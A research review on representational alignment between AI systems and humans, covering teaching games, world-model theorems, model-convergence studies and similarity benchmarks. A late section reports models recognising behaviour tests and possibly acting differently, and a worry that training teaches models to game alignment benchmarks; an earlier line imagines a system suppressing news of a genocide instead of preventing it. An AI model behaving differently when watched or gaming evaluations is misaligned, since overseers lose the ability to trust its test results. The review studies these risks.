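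Two networks with the same behaviour can also respond differently to changes in their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper on networks that draw pictures, describes one trained in the usual way to draw a symmetrical skull. When researchers altered its weights, they found that it had encoded the two sides separately.

The same is true of learning. Suppose a teacher wants the wallet networks to predict how much effort an action takes, and gives them a score of 2 for returning the wallet. Each network keeps its hidden layer and adds a new readout with the smallest weights that fit this score. The first network then predicts 0 for keeping the wallet, and the second predicts 2. A network that represented the two actions with a similarity of 0.3, as people do, would predict 0.6. If keeping a wallet takes no effort, the first network is right and the human-like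 network's prediction is slightly too high.

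## Learning from a teacher who represents things differently

The two wallet networks learned different things from the same score. A student whose representation differs from the teacher's can misread what the teacher means, which seems to favour human-like representations when people do the teaching. But Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who made the necessity claim with Wynn, had already found that a student can learn well without human-like representations. Their paper *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) calls alignment with humans "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for making good use of limited data. They presented it at NeurIPS in December 2023, the same month that they and Wynn posted the necessity claim.

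Their opening example is a meeting between a 16th-century alchemist and a 21st-century chemist. Both know their materials well, but they would struggle to explain their values to each other or to draw the same conclusion from an experiment. Suppose the chemist thinks diamond is more like charcoal than like quartz, because diamond and charcoal are both carbon. The alchemist goes by looks and thinks diamond is more like quartz. When the chemist shows him that charcoal burns, he won't expect diamond to burn too, although it does.

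### A line that garbles some of the answers

Sucholutsky and Griffiths model this as a game. Alice, the teacher, sees a new object that Bob, the student, can't. Bob has to work out where it belongs among the objects they both know. Alice may only answer questions of the form "Is it closer to b than to c?", and she answers according to her own representation.

If Bob represents everything as Alice does, each answer gives him up to one bit of information. If he doesn't, some answers that are true in her representation are false in his. Let ε be the probability that this happens, so that their representational alignment is 1 − ε. Alice's answers then reach Bob as if over a bad telephone line that turns some of her yeses into noes and the other way round. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, which is the most useful information that each answer can carry on average:

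C = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, H is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. For ε = 0.9, the two terms swap places and the capacity is again 0.53.

| Share of answers reversed (ε) | Capacity in bits | Answers needed per useful bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
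| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A driver can use directions from a passenger who always confuses left and right, as long as the driver knows about it, but not from one who confuses them half the time. Similarly, if Bob knows that 90% of Alice's answers are wrong for him, he can reverse them all, leaving only 10% wrong. A graph of capacity against alignment is therefore U-shaped, and a reliably opposite representation is as good for learning as a closely matching one.

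So Bob needs a dependable relation between Alice's representation and his own, but the two don't have to resemble each other. Even if the similarities in his representation are as unlike hers as possible, a very short rule, "reverse every answer", is enough to translate between them.

Bob may still be able to learn from Alice even when ε = 0.5. The formula treats the reversals as random, but a fixed representation reverses the answers to the same questions every time. Suppose Bob agrees with Alice on every question about shape and disagrees on every question about colour, and she gets equal numbers of each. Half of her answers are wrong for him, so the formula gives a capacity of zero. But if Bob knows the pattern, he can reverse her answers about colour and lose no information.

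### What the student has to know

According to the paper's theorem, if two students differ in ε, the one whose ε is further from 0.5 needs fewer answers. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it compares only the minimum number of answers for each student, and the student with the smaller minimum may still need more answers. A sender who can choose any code can get close to a line's capacity, but Alice can only answer questions about distances, so Bob may need many more answers than the minimum.

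A more practical difficulty is that Bob has to know how his representation relates to Alice's. If he trusts every answer, he is wrong 10% of the time at ε = 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.9. Less alignment is then always worse for him, and the U-shaped relationship disappears.

Bob can ask Alice five questions about objects he already knows and count how often she contradicts him. If he goes by the majority, he can tell an ε of 0.1 from one of 0.9 more than 99% of the time. But the student has to be built to do this. The learners in the kernel argument never check their similarities, so if those were reversed, they would treat praise for returning a wallet as praise for keeping one.

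*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 480 people learned categories from simulated teachers and couldn't check what they were taught. Teacher and student saw the same items on a grid, but some items had swapped places on one of the grids. The teacher revealed one labelled example per category, and the student labelled the rest. Students generally did better the more closely the two grids matched (their alignment). They did about as well with a teacher who made no mistakes but had an alignment of 0.3 as with one who mislabelled 40% of the items but had an alignment of 0.8.

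The results showed no U-shaped curve, but the experiment was unlikely to produce one. The students had no information about how reliable the teacher was, and random swaps scramble a grid without reversing it.

In simulations from the same study, some teachers adjusted for the difference by working out how the student's grid was arranged and choosing examples to suit it. With a single student, such a teacher was as effective as one with an identical grid. The benefit shrank quickly as the class grew, because one set of examples had to suit many different grids.

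### The U among 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the theory on 491 image-recognition models. They compared how similar each model represented pictures to be with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, covering six sets of pictures. They then trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representations, using 1 to 80 examples of each of 100 new classes.

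The five models most aligned with people learned best at every number of examples. The five least aligned came second, ahead of the five closest to average. The order was the same on unusual pictures. The table gives average accuracy, with models grouped by how strongly their similarities correlated with people's.

| Test pictures | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
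|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because they fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

A model might do well on all of these tests simply because it is better at recognising pictures, so the researchers corrected their correlations for accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs on which the models had trained. The remaining correlations between alignment and accuracy were 0.28 for the deceptive photographs, 0.09 for the renditions and 0.07 for the sketches, and the last was not statistically significant. (When alignment was measured by agreement on Alice's kind of question, they were 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12, all significant.) A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation between models. This is evidence that alignment helps, but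 "often sufficient" is a strong way to describe it.

The averages in the table are not corrected for ImageNet accuracy, which also has a weak U-shaped relation with alignment, so the five models with average alignment may just be worse models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that the U-shaped relation between alignment and few-shot learning remains after this correction, but ImageNet accuracy is not the only possible confounder. Some of the 491 models had also learned from other large collections, such as pictures from Instagram. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that training on larger and more varied data makes models agree with people more, and such training may also improve few-shot learning.

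### Opposite or merely unrelated

In the theory, learning is worst when a model agrees with people on half of the questions, as it would by chance. The statistical test for the U measured how far each model was from the average alignment of all 491 models. That average equals the theory's worst point only if the average model agrees with people no more often than chance, and it probably agrees more often. In *Words are all you need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) tested models from the same software library on three of the same six sets of pictures. The similarities from the 30 best families of image models correlated with people's at between 0.47 and 0.66. For similarities with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.5 means agreement on about two-thirds of the questions.

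If the average model already agrees with people about similarity more than chance would predict, the theory can explain the success of the least aligned models only if they agree much less than chance would predict, because their similarities tend to be the reverse of people's. That seems unlikely. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed models sets of three pictures and checked whether they picked the same odd one out as people did. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and people disagree enough among themselves to limit any model to about 67%. One of the lowest-scoring models reached 37%. A model with reversed similarities would score far below 33%, because it would treat the two pictures that people find most alike as the least alike.

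Those were different models and pictures, so this doesn't settle what the five least aligned of the 491 models were like. But if their representations were merely unrelated to people's, the theory predicts that they should have learned worst of all, and they did better than the average models. In that case, something other than the effect described in the theorem must have caused the U shape in the data.

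The low end may consist largely of one unusual design. Marjieh and colleagues single out a family of models called BEiT, which does very well on ImageNet but matches human similarity judgments poorly. Four of the 491 models belong to this family, enough that they could dominate a group of five.

Or the models may have contained the right information in a form that a similarity score doesn't capture. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices about some of the pictures to fit a linear transformation to each model's representations, then tested it on other pictures. The model that had scored 37% now scored 51%. The classifiers in the few-shot test can also reweight a representation in this way, although one example per class gives them very little data for doing so.

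Whatever the cause, the claim that models can learn well from few examples without human-like representations doesn't depend on the theorem. It only requires examples of models that do. The least aligned models learned better than those with average alignment, though still clearly worse than the most aligned.

The evidence that alignment helps is more mixed when researchers change a model's representations directly. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that adjusting models only to match human similarity judgments disturbed the fine structure of their representations and made them worse at other tasks. When they aligned the broad structure and preserved the fine structure, the models became considerably better at learning from few examples. So a model can benefit from sharing people's broad groupings while keeping its own finer distinctions.

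### From image classes to values

Nothing in the game requires the objects to be pictures. Alice could just as well be answering whether forgetting to invite a friend is closer to teasing him or to missing a train. But a student who learns from such answers relies on the relation between the two representations continuing to hold in cases it hasn't checked. Suppose Bob finds that his representation of everyday actions is 90% reversed, and so reverses every answer. If only 10% of answers are reversed for some new technology, he will now be wrong 90% of the time. (The translators between ontologies face the same problem.)

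A defender of human-like representations could argue that a resemblance between the student's and teacher's representations is more likely to continue than a reversal. That is plausible if the resemblance has a common cause, such as both having learned from the same world. But a student whose representations match the teacher's can also go wrong in new cases, and a student who keeps checking with the teacher may notice when the relation changes. So resemblance is a better bet, but it isn't required.

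Capacity, like a rank correlation, can also hide one terrible error. Suppose one of 50 actions is an atrocity, and Bob gets every question about it wrong and all the others right. Only 6% of the answers would be reversed, and the capacity would still be 0.67 bits.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat value alignment as an exception to the U and call representational alignment a prerequisite for it. They acknowledge that human representations may not help in fields such as protein folding, where a system should fit the laws of physics. With values, the system has to learn people's judgments, which may explain the exception. But the game already treats Alice's answers as correct, and Bob can still match them with a reversed representation, so the theorem doesn't justify treating values differently. The experiments cited for the exception used learners that had fixed similarities and no way to reverse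 or translate them.

The alchemist and the chemist can share values even though they understand substances differently. Like many 16th-century doctors, the alchemist may give mercury to the sick because he wants them to get better. The chemist wants the same thing but knows that mercury is poisonous. She can stop him from harming his patients with it without teaching him the periodic table, as long as he can recognise mercury and believes her warning. But unless he learns which other substances she would group with mercury, she will have to warn him about each one separately.

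## Whether competence by itself makes representations alike

If the alchemist studied until he could reliably predict which substances burn and which are poisonous, he would probably end up grouping them much as the chemist does, without trying to think like her. Similarly, every sufficiently capable AI system might come to represent the world roughly as humans do. Developers would then need no extra work to make these systems' representations human-like, even if value alignment requires them to be.

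A condition that every capable system meets would not help developers much, though, because systems with terrible values would meet it too, just as the skilled bully has human representations. Convergence also wouldn't show that a system needs human-like representations to share human values. Nearly every car has a steering wheel, but people can also steer a car with a joystick. Convergence would still be good news, because the closer a system's concepts are to people's, the easier it is to translate between them.

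### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The most rigorous argument that competence shapes what a system encodes is a theorem about world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, to within a small error. The theorem shows how to infer this map of the environment from an agent's goals and choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, the method that gave the wrong result for Alice, uses a map and a person's behaviour to infer what the person wants.

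The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to push a heavy door ten times, and each push has a 30% chance of opening it. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons. It wins with the left button if the door opens at most r times, and with the right button otherwise.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
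| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A robot that always presses the better button switches from right to left at r = 3. An observer who has never seen the door can infer from this that it opens about 26% to 36% of the time. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at r = 30, and the range narrows to 29.6% to 30.6%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

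Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only a regret bound. For every goal with at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The estimate P̂ of a transition probability P then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, P is 0.3. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible (δ = 0.9), but does so on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, must encode this probability to within about 0.02. But for a rare event with a P of 0.001, even a perfect agent on goals with 101 sub-goals has an error bound of about 0.0045, so the agent could treat the event as impossible without contradicting the theorem. That gap in the guarantee would be serious if the event were a patient's death from a common drug.

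The regret bound may be stricter than necessary. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated any useful bound. The researchers still recovered a transition function whose average error was low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

The result depends on the long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach goals with its next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it chooses perfectly. The theorem shows that an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, contains enough information to build a world model. Richens and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

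### When the agent can't see everything

The original proof covers agents that see the complete state of their environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent may choose at random, provided that it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent. Otherwise it could toss a coin at every either-or choice, and its choices would reveal nothing. It may also see only part of its environment, or none of it.

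In the last case, the robot has no working sensors, so it can't tell whether it has found the door or achieved its goal. It can still succeed, because the goals in the proof have no time limit. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Its only real decision is which button to press, and to get that right it needs to know how often the door opens.

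The result holds because the goals refer to what really happens. Cifuentes points out that it fails if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead. If the robot only has to produce certain sensor readings, and its sensors always give the same reading, it can perform perfectly without any information about the door.

Wentworth's machine has the same problem, since it might suppress news of a genocide instead of preventing the genocide. A system that is good at making reports look right has to represent what makes them look right, which may be quite different from what makes people's lives go well.

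### What a theorem about values would need

People are part of the environment an AI system works in. A system that can reliably get Alice to the bakery, get a contract signed or calm a frightened patient must encode a good deal about how people react. A theorem of this kind might therefore show that capable systems have to model human behaviour. But as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour isn't enough to work out what that person wants.

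To recover values, a researcher would need either-or choices that depend on them. The robot clearing out the elderly woman's house might have to choose between saving her grandchild's drawing and saving r euros of her money. The researcher could raise r until the robot switches, which would show how much the robot estimates the drawing is worth to her. This would reveal her values only if somebody scored each choice by what she really cares about. Scoring by whether she approves of what she sees could instead produce a good model of her approval.

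The competence assumption would also have to change, because the robot would need to be good at choosing what the woman wants, not just at opening doors. The theorem would then show that a system which reliably acts on human values must encode them, but not that capable systems come to act on those values.

Another assumption may be impossible to meet for some of the outcomes people care about most. Richens and colleagues require that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the robot can always go back and push the door again under the same conditions. But nobody can revive a dead patient to try a different treatment, or repeat the first betrayal of a friend.

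Two later papers describe more directly what an agent has to encode. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers an agent that bets on outcomes and has to rely on its memory. Suppose a hospital robot must bet on whether each of two patients would want doctors to restart their heart. Given what the patients said last week, "yes" has a 90% chance of being right for one and a 10% chance for the other. If the robot's memory is in the same state for both, it has to bet the same way on both, and on average it loses at least 44% of the success it could have had. An agent with low average losses therefore can't confuse many such pairs.

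"Many" matters because if only one test in a thousand involves a pair like this, confusing them lowers the robot's average performance by just 0.04%. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. Developers who want a system to tell a harmful action from a harmless one need tasks in which that difference matters.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same visible situation, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them. But if some action does well in both, the memory may not need to. A robot that asks before throwing away any piece of paper can protect the drawing without knowing which papers are keepsakes. So a system that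 has a safe option for both cases may not have to encode every difference that the distinctions reading lists.

None of this means that different systems will have the same similarity matrix. Nayebi proves that if two agents' losses go to zero and their memories contain no unnecessary distinctions, a reversible recoding turns one memory into the other. But that recoding can be any one-to-one relabelling. One robot could store three patients as 1, 2 and 3 and another as 1, 900 and 2, which changes which patients are close together. The two wallet networks make identical choices, so the method of Richens and colleagues would recover the same world model from both. A theorem based on behaviour alone gives no reason to favour one network over the other.

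### Why real models might converge anyway

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to think real systems may still be more alike than they have to be. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far from it. To predict where a thrown ball will land, it helps to know its position, speed and spin, but not how its molecules are arranged. Wentworth proposes that much of the world can be summarized compactly in this way, that a wide variety of learning systems will discover roughly the same summaries, and that many of them are concepts people already use. If he is right, even an AI with an unfamiliar design would end up with something like our concept of a ball.

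Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes it as the claim that models become more alike as they become more capable because they all approximate the same underlying reality. A photograph of a sleeping dog and the caption "a dog asleep on a sofa" are both records of the same dog. A vision model trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text might therefore arrange their representations of dogs, sofas and sleep in similar ways.

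Huh and colleagues used pictures and their captions to test whether more capable models have more similar representations. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model represented as most similar to it, and checked whether a language model represented those pictures' captions as most similar to the first picture's caption. More capable language models matched the vision models more often. Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because larger models are better at finding simple solutions, and because each additional task rules out some of the representations a model could have used.

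### Scores that rise with size

More capable models also tend to be larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

Long representations can make unrelated models look alike. A common measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' complete similarity matrices and gives 1 for a perfect match. If the models use many more numbers per item than there are items, even random representations make each item similar to itself and about equally unlike every other item. Two unrelated models then have nearly the same matrix, so their CKA score is high. In the tests of the Platonic hypothesis, representations had up to eight times as many numbers per item as there were items.

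The number of layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so larger models have more chances to match by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, then recomputed the best match many times. They took as a threshold the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

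(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the pairs agreed more about which items are close to each other, but this trend was much weaker for how close the items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

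In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the local and global measures differ in more than scale, because the local one depends only on which items are neighbours, while the global one also depends on exact similarities. They built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model, then counts how many links two models share. By this measure, more capable models were also more alike globally. The trend faded when the lengths of the links had to match too.

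Shi, Han and colleagues dispute both conclusions in their October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the links that models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also show that calibrating the best match over many layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's features without comparing any models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, calibrated CKA still rose with model size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

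The evidence for shared neighbours also has limits. Shi and colleagues report that another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap collapses when researchers use many more items but keep the number of neighbours fixed. They attribute at least part of this to the comparison becoming finer. Among a thousand pictures, the ten most similar to a spaniel may be dogs of any kind, while among a million they may all be spaniels on sofas. Two models that agree about dogs in general can still disagree about which spaniels are most alike.

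Two learners can also rank similarities identically and still reach opposite moral verdicts, as the car-window example showed. And a correlation of 0.85 means only that overlap grows steadily with capability, so the overlap could still be small.

### Untrained models that look more alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, lower than the 0.864 average for pairs of untrained models with random weights.

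Untrained models scored as more alike than trained ones, which we wouldn't expect if convergence came from learning about the world. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from the models' architecture. An untrained network passes on a scrambled version of its input, so two of them may look alike mainly because they received the same text. The scores are also uncalibrated, and the models use far more numbers to represent a problem than there were problems. So the result doesn't show that training makes models less alike in any way that matters, but it does mean a high raw score is poor evidence of shared understanding.

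Trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas models can answer questions about everyday life correctly in many ways. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, but it fits Nayebi's result that tasks determine which distinctions an agent needs. If the explanation is right, competence at moral questions would produce less convergence than competence at arithmetic, since people can reach the same moral verdict for many reasons.

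The similarity also varied within the models. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 up to that point and 0.274 after it. So the models encoded the questions similarly but had much less in common as they produced their answers. For values, the later stage matters at least as much, because a system has to respond well to a request involving a lost wallet as well as recognise that it involves one.

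### Converging on each other or on people

Models' representations could become more alike without becoming more like people's, because models share designs, training methods and much of their data with each other but not with people. The BEiT models were competent at labelling photographs but did not judge similarity as people do.

Brain scans offer a more direct comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with recordings of human brain activity, and concluded that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one of them compared trained models with untrained models of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a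 child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, even though the extra training made the models better at predicting text.

Even the favourable results mostly concern translation. In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activity to the brain's and measured how well the map's predictions matched the scans. Such a map can predict well even when the similarity matrices differ, as with the two wallet networks.

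Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so any resemblance between their representations and human ones may come from copying people rather than from competence. The resemblance might disappear in a very capable system trained mostly on simulations or machine-generated data. A capable system that had learned little from people and still sorted the world into the same categories would be much better evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis.

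Landau and Keren add that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a horse mistaken for a dog in bad light. If the same internal state occurs for dogs and for badly lit horses, its causes alone don't settle whether it represents dogs or things that look like dogs. Two models may agree perfectly because they make the same mistake, such as representing a real diamond as very similar to a picture of one on a screen. On Landau and Keren's account, researchers also have to find out how the rest of the system uses the state.

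### From ordinary objects to values

The argument that different systems will form similar concepts of ordinary objects relies on those objects being a common cause of the data the systems learn from. Dogs affect photographs, captions and what people see, so anything that learns from these has a reason to form a concept of dogs. What people value also leaves traces, but mainly in what they say and do. A system that learned only from weather records might form our concept of a storm, but those records would give it no reason to form our concept of cruelty.

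Language models do learn from people's praise, blame and arguments, so they might converge on moral concepts too. The earlier studies of their internal activity give mixed evidence that they have. Brain scans add very little, since López-Cardona and colleagues' review includes just one study of moral judgment. That study trained language models further on moral problems or on brain recordings, and neither kind of training consistently made the models more like brains or better at the task. The models were small and old, though, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

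Different minds also seem less likely to converge on human values than on the concept of a dog. Wentworth expects them to converge on concepts like temperature, but happiness may not be such a concept. Speakers of different languages group common actions differently, so even a system that converged on human moral concepts would match some people's concepts more closely than others'.

Greater competence could even make systems less like people. If capable systems converge because they all approximate reality, they will resemble humans only where humans are right. They will differ from Alice about the courtyard door while she is mistaken. An alchemist who learned chemistry by studying the world would agree less and less with his contemporaries about mercury. He would still have to remember what they believed to explain why they should stop taking it.

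## Evidence that would tell representational from behavioural alignment

A system can be competent and behave well without sorting the world as people do, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether it does. Suppose two robots each clear out houses for a year without throwing away a single keepsake. One groups objects much as their owners do, while the other groups them by material and has learned a long but reliable rule for which pieces of paper, metal and cloth to keep. Researchers won't discover this difference by watching the robots clear more houses of the same kind.

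If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases from the same source is below 0.3%. But a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 3,000 mistakes in a million requests, and the calculation doesn't apply to requests from other sources.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. On the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behaviour tests, and a judge model scored each one. The judge model concluded that in 43% of them, Claude had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema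 points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take risks that it considers imaginary.

Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" in its models. It cites experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

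Three researchers at METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report.

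The evidence gives some reassurance about what these models could do if they were misaligned, but much less about whether they are. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. More tests of the same kind may not help much. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

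Almost none of this evidence concerns whether the models represent the world as people do. The internal readings in Anthropic's tests come closest, but they measure only whether something inside the model corresponds to one human concept, "this is a test". The same method would work just as well on a model whose similarity matrix looked nothing like ours.

### Word meanings inside and outside the model

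A few studies have measured both a model's internal similarities and its answers on the same task. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 small and mid-sized language models on 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The researchers derived a choice from each model's internal activity at a single layer by checking which word had the higher cosine similarity to the third. They also asked the 15 models trained to follow instructions to type an answer.

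The table shows how often each kind of choice matched the majority of people for some of the models trained to follow instructions. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the average person scored 0.82.

| Model | Best internal layer | Typed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
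| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The similarities between the smallest models' internal representations were about as human-like as those in the largest models, but the smallest models' answers were no better than guesses. This is good evidence that human-like representations aren't sufficient for human-like behaviour, even when the task is only to judge similarity.

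Linhardt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model's internal agreement with people sets a rough upper limit on its agreement in behaviour. Of the eleven models that gave usable answers, seven gave answers that matched people less often than their best layer did, two equally often, and two slightly more often. The difference for each of the last two was only 0.01, or about 25 sets of words, which could easily be chance.

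If such a limit held for values, it would be the kind of evidence needed to support the necessity claim. But this study tests similarity judgments, where a limit is least surprising. A model has to compute similarities somewhere to say whether "cat" is closer to "rat" or "meow", but it can decide whether to return a wallet without computing how similar returning it is to keeping it.

The limit may also have another cause. Most people said that "cat" is closer to "meow" than to "rat", while every model without instruction training chose "rat". The question doesn't specify which kind of closeness it means, and a model's layers and its answers may both go wrong on such words because both come from the same training text. To test whether internal similarities limit the answers, researchers could make a large model's similarities less human-like and see whether its answers get worse.

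The models also matched people's choices better than they matched how strongly people agreed on them. The correlation between that agreement and how clearly a model's internal similarities favoured one word was below 0.4. A system that can't tell contested questions about values from settled ones could be confidently wrong about what people want.

### Two ways to compare the same ratings

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 211 students and several language models to rate 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang. Half were altered versions that no longer carried the original meaning, such as "eat the bullet" instead of "bite the bullet". Each sentence had 40 questions, such as how loud or sentimental it was, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

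To measure surface agreement, the researchers averaged the ratings over all sentences of one kind, such as idioms, and correlated people's 40 averages with the model's. To measure agreement in similarity structure, they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as a point in space and computed the distance between every two sentences. They then correlated people's distances with the model's. These are the overall results with the more detailed of two prompts:

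| Model | Surface agreement | Similarity structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With the simpler prompt, Llama showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.31 for surface agreement with people and 0.49 for structural agreement. The other three models still scored higher on surface agreement than on structural agreement.

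Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations. That may be true, but their results can't show it, because they compared two summaries of behaviour, both calculated from the same ratings, and didn't look inside the models. The averages hide a lot, since a model can rate one idiom too high and another too low and still get the average for idioms right. Such errors usually change the distances between sentences.

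Part of the gap could also be noise in people's ratings. To check this, the researchers divided the participants into two random halves and correlated the halves with each other. They treat the result as an upper limit for the models, but half a panel gives noisier averages than the whole panel, so a model can in principle do better. If the two halves have a correlation of r, a system that perfectly matched people's underlying average should have a correlation with the full panel of about

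√(2r / (1 + r)).

The paper gives values of r for similarity structure between 0.75 and 0.85 in one passage and above 0.95 in another. Even with the lower figures, noise in people's ratings would limit a model's score only to between 0.93 and 0.96. GPT-4 scored between 0.60 and 0.85 on the unaltered sentences, so that noise doesn't explain the whole gap, though noise in GPT-4's own ratings might explain some of the rest.

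### Similar internal states, different replies

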